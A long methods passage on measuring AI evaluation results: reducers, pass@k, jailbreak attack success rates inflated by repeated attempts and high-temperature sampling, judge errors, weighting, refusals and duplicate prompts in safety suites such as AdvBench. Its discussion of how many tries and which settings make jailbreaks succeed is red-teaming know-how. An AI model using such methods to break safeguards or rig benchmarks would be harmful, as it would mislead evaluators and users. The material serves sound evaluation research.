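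The reducers at_least_5 and pass_at_5 are easy to confuse. A prompt passes at_least_5 only if at least five responses succeeded, while pass_at_5 estimates the chance of at least one success in five tries. Inspect lets a user raise the number of epochs without changing the reducer that the test's author chose, and with an at_least reducer this makes a prompt more likely to pass. If each response has a 10% chance of success and the author chose at_least_2, the prompt passes about 8% of the time with five epochs and about 61% of the time with twenty. Scores from max also tend to rise with more epochs. With pass_at_5, extra epochs only make the estimate more precise, because it still describes five tries.

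Ties can also change the average. If prompt C had five safe and five unsafe responses, neither verdict would have a majority, and Inspect would leave the prompt unscored. Inspect's metrics skip unscored prompts, so the average would cover only A, B and D and rise from 25% to 33.3%. An odd number of epochs prevents ties between two verdicts, provided the judge reaches a verdict on every response.

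Some metrics ignore the reducer. The frequency metric counts every response separately, so in the running example it would give 45% of the sixty responses as unsafe, compared with a mean of 27.5%. Inspect combines only the main score of each response, and for any extra information stored with a score, it keeps the value from the first epoch. UK AISI therefore warns against storing numbers in that extra information if a custom metric will later average them, since the result would describe only the first epoch.

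### Attack success rates

Safety testers often try to get a model to comply with a harmful request by disguising the request or changing how the model generates its output. Such attempts are called *jailbreaks*, and papers usually report their *attack success rate*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rate normally counts goals, meaning the harmful requests, rather than individual attacks, and that papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. If every response in the running example is an attempt, the success rate is 45% per attempt and 75% per request.

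Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates on the model Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a competing one. Huang and colleagues' method generated eight responses under each of 49 text-generation settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The competing method got a single response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two rates can't show which method is more effective. A fairer comparison would have used 392 of the 500 versions of each request that the competing method produced along the way.

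They then tested how much of the advantage came from the settings. For each of 100 requests, they collected 49 responses under every setting, including some added settings with a higher *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the rate of getting at least one success in 49 responses rose considerably with temperature.

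This could happen because requests responded differently to temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the average. With 49 tries, however, a request whose chance rises from zero to a few percent becomes much more likely to succeed at least once, while one whose chance falls from 80% to 60% is still almost certain to. The pattern was less clear for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-response rate also rose with temperature, so the settings had some effect even without repeated tries.

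In a third test, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the judges were different. Some of the requests were also fairly harmless, which makes compliance easier to obtain. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% is weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that a method given fifty attempts should be compared with a baseline given fifty attempts.

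The same label can refer to different scores. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds, while others use it for the success rate of the single best version across all requests. If there are four requests, and one version works only on the first two while another works only on the last two, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. Readers usually can't correct the figures without detailed logs, and the researchers had to run new experiments for their own case study.

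### When the number of attempts changes

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 requests and three judges. One judge searched for phrases that models use to refuse, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model with written scoring instructions. The choice of judge alone could move a method from first place to last. One method's success rate was 96% under the phrase search and 2.7% under the language-model judge.

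They then changed the number of attempts for two methods on one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and kept the language model as judge:

| Method | Original attempts | Success rate | Revised attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. It's unclear how much of this reversal came from the number of responses, because the change also reduced rewriting's starting points from five to one. Each round of a search builds on the previous one, so five rounds from one starting point may explore fewer possibilities than five separate attempts. Rewriting also uses extra model calls to revise and check its requests, so equalizing the number of responses doesn't equalize the number of calls. Nguyen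 and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant because they didn't repeat the whole experiment.

The change for DeepInception is easier to interpret, because the method made more attempts without changing how it searched. If each of the 50 requests had a 32% chance of success per try, five independent tries would have raised the rate to about 85%. If each request always succeeded or always failed, the rate would have stayed at 32%. The observed 66% is between these two rates, so the extra tries alone could explain the whole increase.

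The original version of rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request, but the final score came from the last response of each of the five searches, so calling it "best of 25" could be misleading. A paper should give both the number of responses generated and the number judged, because both can affect the rate.

Many attack methods stop as soon as a response counts as a success. This doesn't affect the rate of "at least one success", since later attempts couldn't change it, but it makes the mean too high. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the tester always stops at the first success, some requests will have one success in one attempt, others one in two, and so on. The average of these shares is about 69%, not 50%. The formula for pass@k doesn't apply either, because it is valid only if the tester fixed the number of responses in advance.

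### How judge errors accumulate

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a judge that is accurate enough for a mean can be far too inaccurate for an "at least one" score. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe response, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as unsafe, and these mistakes are independent. The mean will be about 1%. With fifty responses per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, so about 39.5% of requests will count as successful attacks under "at least one".

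Nguyen and colleagues give this calculation as an illustration, but one of their experiments suggests that the problem occurs in practice. They sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat a hundred times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. All three judges had given a success rate of zero when there was one response per request. With a hundred, the phrase search gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the language model 50%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal. An informal check by hand put the rate at about 42%.

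That figure rests on one author's judgement, and nobody had independently checked the language model as a judge for this purpose. Still, if the real rate was anywhere near 40%, a test with one response per request would have missed a substantial risk. The experiment also suggests that repeated responses can lead a weak judge to find unsafe behaviour that isn't there. Testers who use "at least one" should therefore check by hand the responses that decided the result. If they stop at the first success, there is at most one such response per request.

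### Matching the rule to the use

The score of one response per prompt, or the mean score of several, reflects typical use, because most people ask once and act on the answer. Milletarì and Kundu treat the single-attempt rate as a central measure because users shouldn't have to repeat a request to get a task done. The mean score of ten responses estimates the same quantity as the score of one, with less noise.

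Counting a prompt as solved if at least one response succeeds suits a user who can keep trying and can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as choosing the best of k samples using an oracle that already knows the automatic checks. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one program each and 77.5% when the checks were used to choose from a hundred. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of a hundred tries depended on having a way to identify a correct program.

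A persistent user making harmful requests may be able to tell which response succeeded. Someone who wants a working computer program can run it, but someone with no expertise may be unable to tell a correct dangerous answer from a wrong one. Unlike in a repeated test, a real user can also reword the request after each refusal, which may make them more successful than the formula predicts, or the service may block them after a few attempts. The value of k, the number of tries, should reflect what such a person could plausibly do. A rate for 392 tries is much more relevant to an automated attack than to someone typing into a chat window.

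Counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds every time measures reliability. This suits an agent that processes refunds all day, because a customer whose refund fails isn't helped by the agent's success with other customers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the single-attempt rate as a measure of capability and the share of tasks solved on every run as a measure of reliability. It compares conditions by counting the tasks that enter or leave the group the agent always solves. For safety, the corresponding rate is the share of prompts that get a safe response every time. This rate, too, has to be reported with the number of tries, because any model with a small chance of failure will look less reliable over a hundred runs than over three.

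The majority rule has a narrower use, in scoring systems that generate several answers and return the most common one, because that is the answer the user sees. For other systems, the rule can hide a serious risk, since a prompt that gets an unsafe response two times in five counts as safe.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, so a tester doesn't have to choose a single number. A table with the number of responses and successes for each prompt is even more useful, because readers can calculate the mean, pass@k and pass^k from it for any k up to the number of responses. Extrapolating to a larger k is much riskier. Prompt A's ten responses were all safe, but they are weak evidence about what would happen in a hundred, because a prompt with a 25% chance of an unsafe response would still produce ten safe ones in a row about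 6% of the time.

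## From prompt scores to a test score

Once every prompt has a score, the tester has to combine the prompts into a score for the test. Nearly always, the result is a weighted average:

S = (w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_m s_m) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m)

where s_i is the score of prompt i, w_i is its weight and m is the number of prompts. Testers who never mention weights have still chosen some. In the running example, pooling all sixty responses weights each prompt by its number of responses, which is why the unsafe rate is 45% instead of the 27.5% that equal weights give. The tester could also average the fraud prompts (30%) and the weapons prompts (50%) separately and then take the mean of the two categories, which is 40%.

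| What counts equally | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 45% |
| Prompts | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Categories | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25% | 41.7% | 40% |

D's weight in the last row is high because D belongs to both categories.

A short formula gives the gap between the first two rates. If n_i is the number of responses to prompt i,

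pooled average − equal-weight average = Cov(n, s) / mean(n)

The covariance, Cov(n, s), measures the tendency of prompts with more responses to have higher scores. Here it is 2.625, and dividing it by the mean number of responses, 15, gives a gap of 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. If scores were uncorrelated with the numbers of responses, the two averages would be equal, even if some prompts had many more responses than others.

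### Averages over subjects, languages and tests

The same choice comes up when testers combine subjects, languages or whole tests. A *pooled average*, or micro-average, counts every row equally, so larger groups have more weight. An *equal-weight average*, or macro-average, averages the rows within each group first and then averages the group scores.

Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 law questions and 90% of 50 astronomy questions correctly. The pooled average, 66%, is the chance of a correct answer to a question drawn at random from the whole test. The equal-weight average, 75%, is the chance if someone first picks a subject at random and then a question within it. Neither predicts how often a user will get a correct answer, unless the user's questions come in the same proportions. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) addresses this by defining a ranking of models for any chosen mix of prompts,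 such as one person's chat history.

In lm-evaluation-harness, the weight_by_size setting controls how subtask scores are averaged. According to the harness's *Groups & Benchmarks*, the default is the pooled average, and switching the setting off gives every subtask the same weight. MMLU uses the pooled average across its 57 subjects, which is equivalent to putting all its questions into a single dataset.

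A single table can mix the two conventions. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* reports equal-weight accuracy for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but pooled accuracy for two other tests. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether research agents can find the papers that experts chose for a literature survey. It uses a pooled average for recall (the share of the experts' papers that the agent found) and an equal-weight average for precision (the share of the agent's papers that were on the experts' list). The best agent's recall is 20.92% when every paper counts equally and 22.14% when every survey does, and the agents rank in the same order either way.

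The gap can be far larger. Batzner and colleagues surveyed the results collected in Every Eval Ever and found that the inference platform, the service that ran the model, is missing or unknown in 98% of all rows. But when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, the average format includes it in 27% of its rows. The formats that supply most of the rows must therefore hardly ever include it. An analyst who wants to compare platforms should use the 98%, because that is the share of the data they would lose. The 27% is a better measure of reporting habits across formats, though it doesn't mean that 27% of the formats report the platform.

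### Families of related tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, weights some tasks more than others. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a collection of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with one to twenty similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, explains that METR reduces the weight of large families to keep the mix diverse, because a model's results within a family are correlated.

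METR gives each task a weight of 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family. For a family of sixteen, this is a compromise between two simpler rules:

| Rule | Weight of each task | Total weight of the family |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 1 | 16 |
| Square root | 1/4 | 4 |
| Equal families | 1/16 | 1 |

A family with a single task has a total weight of 1 under all three rules. METR applies the weights to each task's success rate, so running a task more often doesn't increase its weight.

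Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that weighting tasks equally estimates performance on a task drawn at random from the collection, while weighting families equally estimates performance on a family drawn at random. Square-root weighting falls between the two and has no such simple interpretation. It is reasonable if sixteen crossword tasks provide more evidence than one but much less than sixteen unrelated tasks would, though that argument also supports other intermediate weightings.

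The weights seem to matter only moderately. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), estimates from overall success rates alone were usually within 25% of the original ones, and METR attributes most of the difference to the weighting. Leaving tasks out, which gives them a weight of zero, can have a larger effect. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost twelve hours to just over seven, mainly because the excluded tasks included five machine-learning research tasks on which it had done very well.

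### When the weights change a ranking

If one model beats another in every category, it stays ahead under any set of weights applied to both. If each model wins at least one category, the choice of weights determines which ranks higher. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that 29.5% of model pairs change order between questions on science and questions on art and sports. A tester could put either model in such a pair ahead by changing the proportion of questions from each group.

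Changing the weights often makes little difference to a ranking. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Their pooled and equal-weight rankings had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical rankings. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, averages nine metrics. Six of them depend on a language model as judge, so these have two thirds of the weight, perhaps unintentionally. Reducing their share to half gave a ranking of the 13 models that had a rank correlation of 0.974 with the original, which corresponds to one of the 78 pairs of models changing places.

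Two ways of weighting tests can produce highly correlated results and still put different models first. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) introduced a leaderboard that gives five tests equal weight. Two of them, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, have 448 and 1,000 questions respectively, so each GPQA question counts more than twice as much as an MMLU-Pro question. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with a mean of 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. It ranked first mainly because of its score on Omni-MATH, a mathematics test, and other models were best on each of the remaining four. The gap was small enough that a modest cut in the weight of Omni-MATH could have changed the winner.

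### Mean win rate

Averaging scores from different tests is awkward when one test reports accuracy and another a grade from 1 to 10. Earlier HELM leaderboards avoided this problem by using the *mean win rate*, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. It depends only on the order of the models on each test, so the tests can use different scales.

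But its dependence on the other models in the table can change a ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example with two models and three tests. Model P scores 10, 10 and 10, and model Q scores 12, 12 and 8. Adding weaker models that score 9 on every test changes the order of P and Q:

| Models in the table | P's mean win rate | Q's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 33.3% | 66.7% |
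| P, Q and one weaker model | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| P, Q and two weaker models | 77.8% | 66.7% |

P and Q perform as before, but each newcomer gives P another win on all three tests, while Q gains wins on only two and loses on the third. Models can also benefit from missing results. In another example from the same paper, a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6, below a rival with 0.8 on every test. If the third result is left out, the model's average rises to 0.9 and it moves ahead.

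Xu and colleagues switched from the win rate to the mean score in 2025 because a model's win rate depends on the other models in the comparison and can change when tiny differences in score reverse ranks. Averaging scores across tests requires a common scale, so they converted the 1-to-10 grades of WildBench, a test of dialogue, to a range of 0 to 1. This conversion also affects how much each test counts, because a test with more widely spread scores has more influence on the ranking.

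One argument for mean win rate, which HELM's change didn't address, is that it is harder to rig than the ordinary mean. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put the model first. For MMLU, the median over 22 models was 44.5 of the 57 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the ordinary mean. For BIG-Bench Hard, it was 22 of the 24 reasoning tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the ordinary mean. The calculation assumes that training on a task brings a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. This makes cheating look easier than it is, but the same assumption applies to both rules.

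Gordienko and colleagues also consider ranking two models by which wins on more tests. Adding a third model can't change that result, but the method can produce a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. Leaderboards that keep the mean win rate should at least recalculate it for a fixed list of models before anyone compares figures from different dates.

### Simpson's paradox

A model can score higher than another in every category and still score lower overall if the categories are weighted differently for the two models. The weights can easily differ when a program pools only the valid responses, those the judge was able to score.

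Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Model X answers all of them. Model Y answers all the easy questions but runs out of time on 80 of the hard ones, and the program drops those 80 from the results.

| Category | X: correct / valid | Y: correct / valid |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 / 100 (90%) | 85 / 100 (85%) |
| Hard | 40 / 100 (40%) | 6 / 20 (30%) |
| Pooled | 130 / 200 (65%) | 91 / 120 (75.8%) |

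X scores higher than Y in both categories, but Y leads by more than ten points in the pooled result. Half of X's valid responses are to hard questions, compared with a sixth of Y's, so Y's average is based mostly on answers to easy questions. If both categories count equally for both models, X scores 65% and Y scores 57.5%.

Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes it for language models as one model being better in every instance but worse overall. The best-known example, retold in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had higher admission rates in most of the departments that the paper shows. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. When the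 paper weights both sexes' admission rates by each department's total number of applicants, women have the higher overall rate.

### Refusals, timeouts and failed judgements

Equal category weights restore the order of X and Y, but they don't recover the missing answers. Y's 30% on hard questions is based only on the twenty it finished, which were probably among the easier ones. The tester has to decide how to count the timeouts. If a user would also have got no answer, a timeout should count as a failure, and Y's score is 91 out of 200, or 45.5%. If the tester's own network failed, it makes sense to run the question again.

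When neither applies, the tester can calculate bounds. If all 80 missing answers were wrong, Y would score 45.5%, and if all were right, 85.5%. X's 65% lies between these bounds, so the tester can't tell which model would have scored higher if Y had finished. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of missing responses, here 40%.

Statisticians distinguish results that are missing completely at random from those whose absence depends on the question or on the result itself. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as causes of results missing completely at random. This may be fair for slow connections, but refusals usually depend on the prompt.

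They can also depend on settings that have little to do with the topic. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) included two veterinary questions that some models refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused none of 480 attempts when it had a fixed allowance for reasoning before it answered, but it refused between 471 and 479 in each of two other configurations. Averaging only the answered attempts would have meant comparing 480 responses from the first configuration with nine or fewer from each of the others. The paper left both questions out of its main comparison, which keeps the weights equal but narrows the range of questions covered.

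In safety tests, a refusal is often the desired outcome, so dropping it makes a model look more dangerous. Suppose the six safe responses to prompt D were all refusals and the judge returned no verdict on them. D's unsafe share would rise from 80% to 100%, the pooled rate from 45% to 50%, and the equal-weight rate from 27.5% to 32.5%. In a test of ability, dropping refusals usually raises the score.

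Refusals may even be the behaviour the test should have measured. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines tests of social bias that remove refusals before scoring. These tests can't detect whether a model refuses more often when a question mentions one group of people rather than another. The paper found uneven refusals by one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two datasets, which shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

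Judges produce missing results too. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models as judges, one judge declined to assess a quarter of the prompts in a test of relevance, while another declined none. A program that records such refusals as badly formatted verdicts will report a formatting problem that doesn't exist. The wording of the instructions can also change whether a judge answers, so the paper gives worst-case bounds alongside its estimates. Xu and colleagues found that failed requests to a judge were often counted as wrong answers. They now average the verdicts of three judges, so that a score remains if one fails.

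Testers can check how much these decisions matter by repeating the analysis with different choices. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, compares 48 versions of its analysis. The versions differ, for example, in whether they drop refusals or fill them in with the most common answer, whether they pool the valid responses or average the prompts, and whether they keep prompts with fewer than five valid runs. Such a comparison needs no new responses, but it can't reveal an error that all the versions share, so readers still need the number of attempts, valid responses, refusals and failures in each category.

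### Severe harms and common harms

All the averages so far treat one unsafe response as equal to any other. Many researchers think that a safety score should give more weight to help with a deadly weapon than to help with a petty scam, and several tests now do this. *SciHazard* (2026), which covers dangerous scientific requests, scores each response as

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. E rates how practical the answer is, and N rates how much new risk it adds, each from 1 to 4. The least useful answer to a request of severity 5 scores 1.25, which is higher than the maximum score of 1 for a request of severity 1.

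The main argument for such weights is that an unweighted rate can improve while the worst risk grows. A model that stops helping with ten scams and starts helping with one weapon has a lower unsafe rate, but few people would call it safer. The usual objection is that the weights are value judgements expressed as numbers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. The researchers chose these multipliers by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

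The severity ratings themselves may be weak. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test with images and text, used the language model GPT-4o to rate the severity of requests from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor and reversible harm and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm. Averaging these ratings implies that a catastrophe is at most ten times as bad as the mildest harm. The scale orders harms sensibly, but it does not justify that ratio.

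Defenders of equal weights can also point out that common harms affect more people. This argument is about frequency, which an unweighted test score doesn't measure either. If f_i is how often users make a request, p_i is the chance of an unsafe response and h_i is the harm that follows, the expected harm is the sum of f_i × p_i × h_i over all requests. Severity and frequency therefore both belong in the weights. Suppose that the fraud prompts A and B each stand for 45% of harmful requests and that C and D each stand for 5%, but that C and D are five times as harmful:

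| Weights | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 27.5% |
| Frequency only | 9.5% |
| Severity only | 42.5% |
| Frequency × severity | 21.1% |

The last figure is the share of possible harm that the model would cause if the assumed values were right. Outsiders seldom know how often users make each kind of request, and estimates of the harm from rare catastrophes are very uncertain. The product is the right measure of expected harm, but it is currently hard to calculate with any confidence.

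A practical compromise is to publish the unsafe rate at each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which tests whether models write secure code, reports a score weighted by severity and type of task, an unweighted score, and the result for every test case.

Rates by severity need a clear denominator as well. Suppose a model gives ten mildly harmful and two severely harmful responses to 100 prompts, and a later version gives two of each. Severe cases rise from 17% to 50% of the unsafe responses but remain 2% of all responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) shows the severity distribution among unsafe responses in the main text and among all responses in an appendix. The distribution among all responses is safer for comparing two models, because training that prevents only mild harms can't make a model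 look worse on it.

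## Repeated and shared prompts in safety scores

Weights can also change by accident when a test contains the same request more than once. In the running example, the average of the two category scores is 40% instead of 27.5%, mainly because prompt D counts in both categories. D makes up a third of the fraud score and half of the weapons score, so its weight in that average is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½, or 41.7%, instead of 25%.

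### How repetition moves a score

Suppose a prompt has an unsafe rate of s and a weight of w, and the remaining prompts have an average rate of r. The score is ws + (1 − w)r. If repetition raises the prompt's weight to w′ without changing how the others compare with each other, the score changes by

(w′ − w)(s − r)

The score changes by the prompt's extra weight times the gap between its rate and the average rate of the other prompts. If the tester lists D twice, its weight rises from 25% to 40%, an increase of 15 points. D's rate is 80% and the others average 10%, a gap of 70 points, so the score rises by 10.5 points, from 27.5% to 38%.

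Listing A twice instead would lower the score to 22%, because A's rate is 0% and the other three prompts average 36.7%. Repeating a prompt therefore makes a model look safer if it handles that prompt well and less safe if it handles it badly. If the repeated prompt's rate matches the average of the others, the score stays the same, but the test still appears to have five prompts when it has only four.

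The rule explains only most of the rise to 40%, because averaging the categories also changes the weights of the other prompts. D's extra weight adds 11.7 points. C now counts more than A or B because it shares its category with one other prompt, while they each share theirs with two. This adds the remaining 0.8 points.

### Five kinds of repetition

| Kind | Effect on the score | Effect on the apparent sample size |
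|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Moves it towards the repeated prompt's rate | Too large |
| Paraphrase | Moves it if some requests have more wordings than others | Too large, though each wording adds some information |
| One template filled many times | Moves it if some templates have more versions than others | Too large, often by a wide margin |
| One prompt in several harm categories | Moves the average of the categories but not the category scores | Too large if someone adds up the categories |
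| One prompt in several test suites | Moves an average over suites but not each suite's own score | Too large if someone pools the suites or treats them as separate evidence |

An exact duplicate of a prompt adds more responses to that prompt. Running D twice with thirty responses each time produces the same kind of data as running it once with sixty. Copies created by a faulty join distort the score in the same way but add no new responses.

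Templates can produce very large prompt counts. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 26 consisted of templates with different words filled in. One of these, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases, or nearly 18,000 per template. This is a sensible way to find out which descriptions a model treats badly, since the sentence around them stays the same. It offers much less evidence about how the model responds to other sentences, because it uses only 26 templates.

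### Duplicates in AdvBench

The best-documented duplicates are in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that many jailbreak studies use. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, the researchers wrote 50 requests, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them, chosen at random, and asked for ten more. This probably explains much of the repetition, because the examples always came from the same 50 requests.

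*SmoothLLM* (2023) pointed out that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for instructions for building a bomb. Together they have 4.6% of the weight in an average over the benchmark, while a single bomb request would have about 0.2% if all the other requests were distinct. The group's extra weight can change a model's unsafe rate by at most 4.4 points.

The bomb requests are only part of the repetition. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave every pair of requests a similarity score and called a request duplicated if it reached a chosen threshold with at least one other. Over 11% of AdvBench was duplicated at a threshold of 0.99, and over 45% at 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, was much less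 repetitive than AdvBench, with 16% duplicated at 0.85.

AdvBench contains more than 57 different requests, even though only 11% are unique, because each group of duplicates also contributes at least one. The comparison with GSM8K is a little unfair, since short requests for harmful help are bound to resemble each other more than mathematics problems about different situations do. But this can hardly explain the 45% at a threshold as strict as 0.95.

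Golchin and Wetter argue that the duplication makes models look safer than they are. It would if models refused the repeated requests more often than the others, but the similarity scores can't show whether they do.

Many researchers avoid the problem by using a subset of 50 requests. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reported results on such a subset because AdvBench contains many duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues used one for the same reason in 2026. At a 50% success rate, the usual formula gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points for 50 requests and 2.2 for 520. But the formula assumes that all 520 results are independent, and many of the requests are duplicates, so using the smaller set loses much less precision than the formula implies.

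### Duplicates that made models look less safe

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent 200 harmful queries to twelve models to test whether they would help with dangerous chemistry and biology. It checked the queries for near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of eight characters, and found 38 redundant queries, all from one set of questions about laboratory protocols. The 66 queries from that set formed only 28 groups, the largest with twelve members, so the 200 queries contained 162 distinct ones.

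Jin and colleagues then recalculated the results, counting each group once. For five of the models, the table shows the share of queries that produced no harmful answer, either because the model refused or because the service returned nothing.

| Model | Each query counts once | Each group counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0% | 22.2% |
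| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46 out of 200 when each query counted once and 46 out of 162 when each group of near-copies counted once. The equal numerators imply that none of the 46 queries without a harmful answer had near-copies, and that the model gave a harmful answer to every query that did. The 48 queries with near-copies formed ten groups. They had 24% of the weight when each query counted once but only 6.2% when each group did, a difference of 17.8 points. The model scored 0% on these queries and 30.3% on the rest. Multiplying the extra weight by this gap gives a fall of 5.4 points, which matches the difference in the table.

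Jin and colleagues write that duplication doesn't shift these averages "in expectation". That would be true if the duplicated queries were typical of the whole set, but in their results, models answered them unusually often. Counting each group once instead of each query hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.99, but it did change some of the gaps between them. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12.5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro when each query counted once, and 17.5 points ahead when each group did.

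### More rows than prompts

Some safety datasets have far more rows than prompts by design. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, published a collection of questions and answers with people's judgements of whether each answer was safe. The larger version can be counted in three ways:

| What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|
| One person's judgement of an answer | 333,963 |
| One distinct question with one answer | 99,734 |
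| One distinct prompt | 16,851 |

The dataset has about six answers and twenty judgements per prompt. This repetition is useful for training, the dataset's main purpose, and Ji and colleagues report the numbers of prompts, answers and judgements. A reader could still misread the published unsafe share of 55.36%, which is a share of judgements, not of prompts or answers.

The smaller version has one judgement per answer, but the number of answers per prompt varies. About 75% of its prompts have three answers and 21% have six, so those with six count twice as much towards the unsafe share of 57.32% as those with three. One answer can also fall under several of the 14 categories of harm, so the category shares can add up to more than 100%. Hate speech and discrimination, for example, often occur together, with a correlation of 0.408. To compare models, Ji and colleagues used a much simpler design,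 with 140 prompts spread evenly over the 14 categories and one answer per model to each prompt.

### Prompts that several suites share

Test suites also borrow prompts from each other. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 published in 2023. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests, of which 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 are new. The suite in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has 313 requests, of which 70% are new and 10% come from AdvBench. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes a later collection that reuses AdvBench's 129 requests for program code.

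If a tester pooled AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, about 49 of the 933 rows would repeat a request already in AdvBench. This is a much smaller problem than the repetition within AdvBench itself, but averaging the suites can make it larger. In an equal-weight average of AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the 18 shared requests have 10.7% of the weight, because each counts once among AdvBench's 520 requests and again among JailbreakBench's 100. If every request counted once, they would have 3%.

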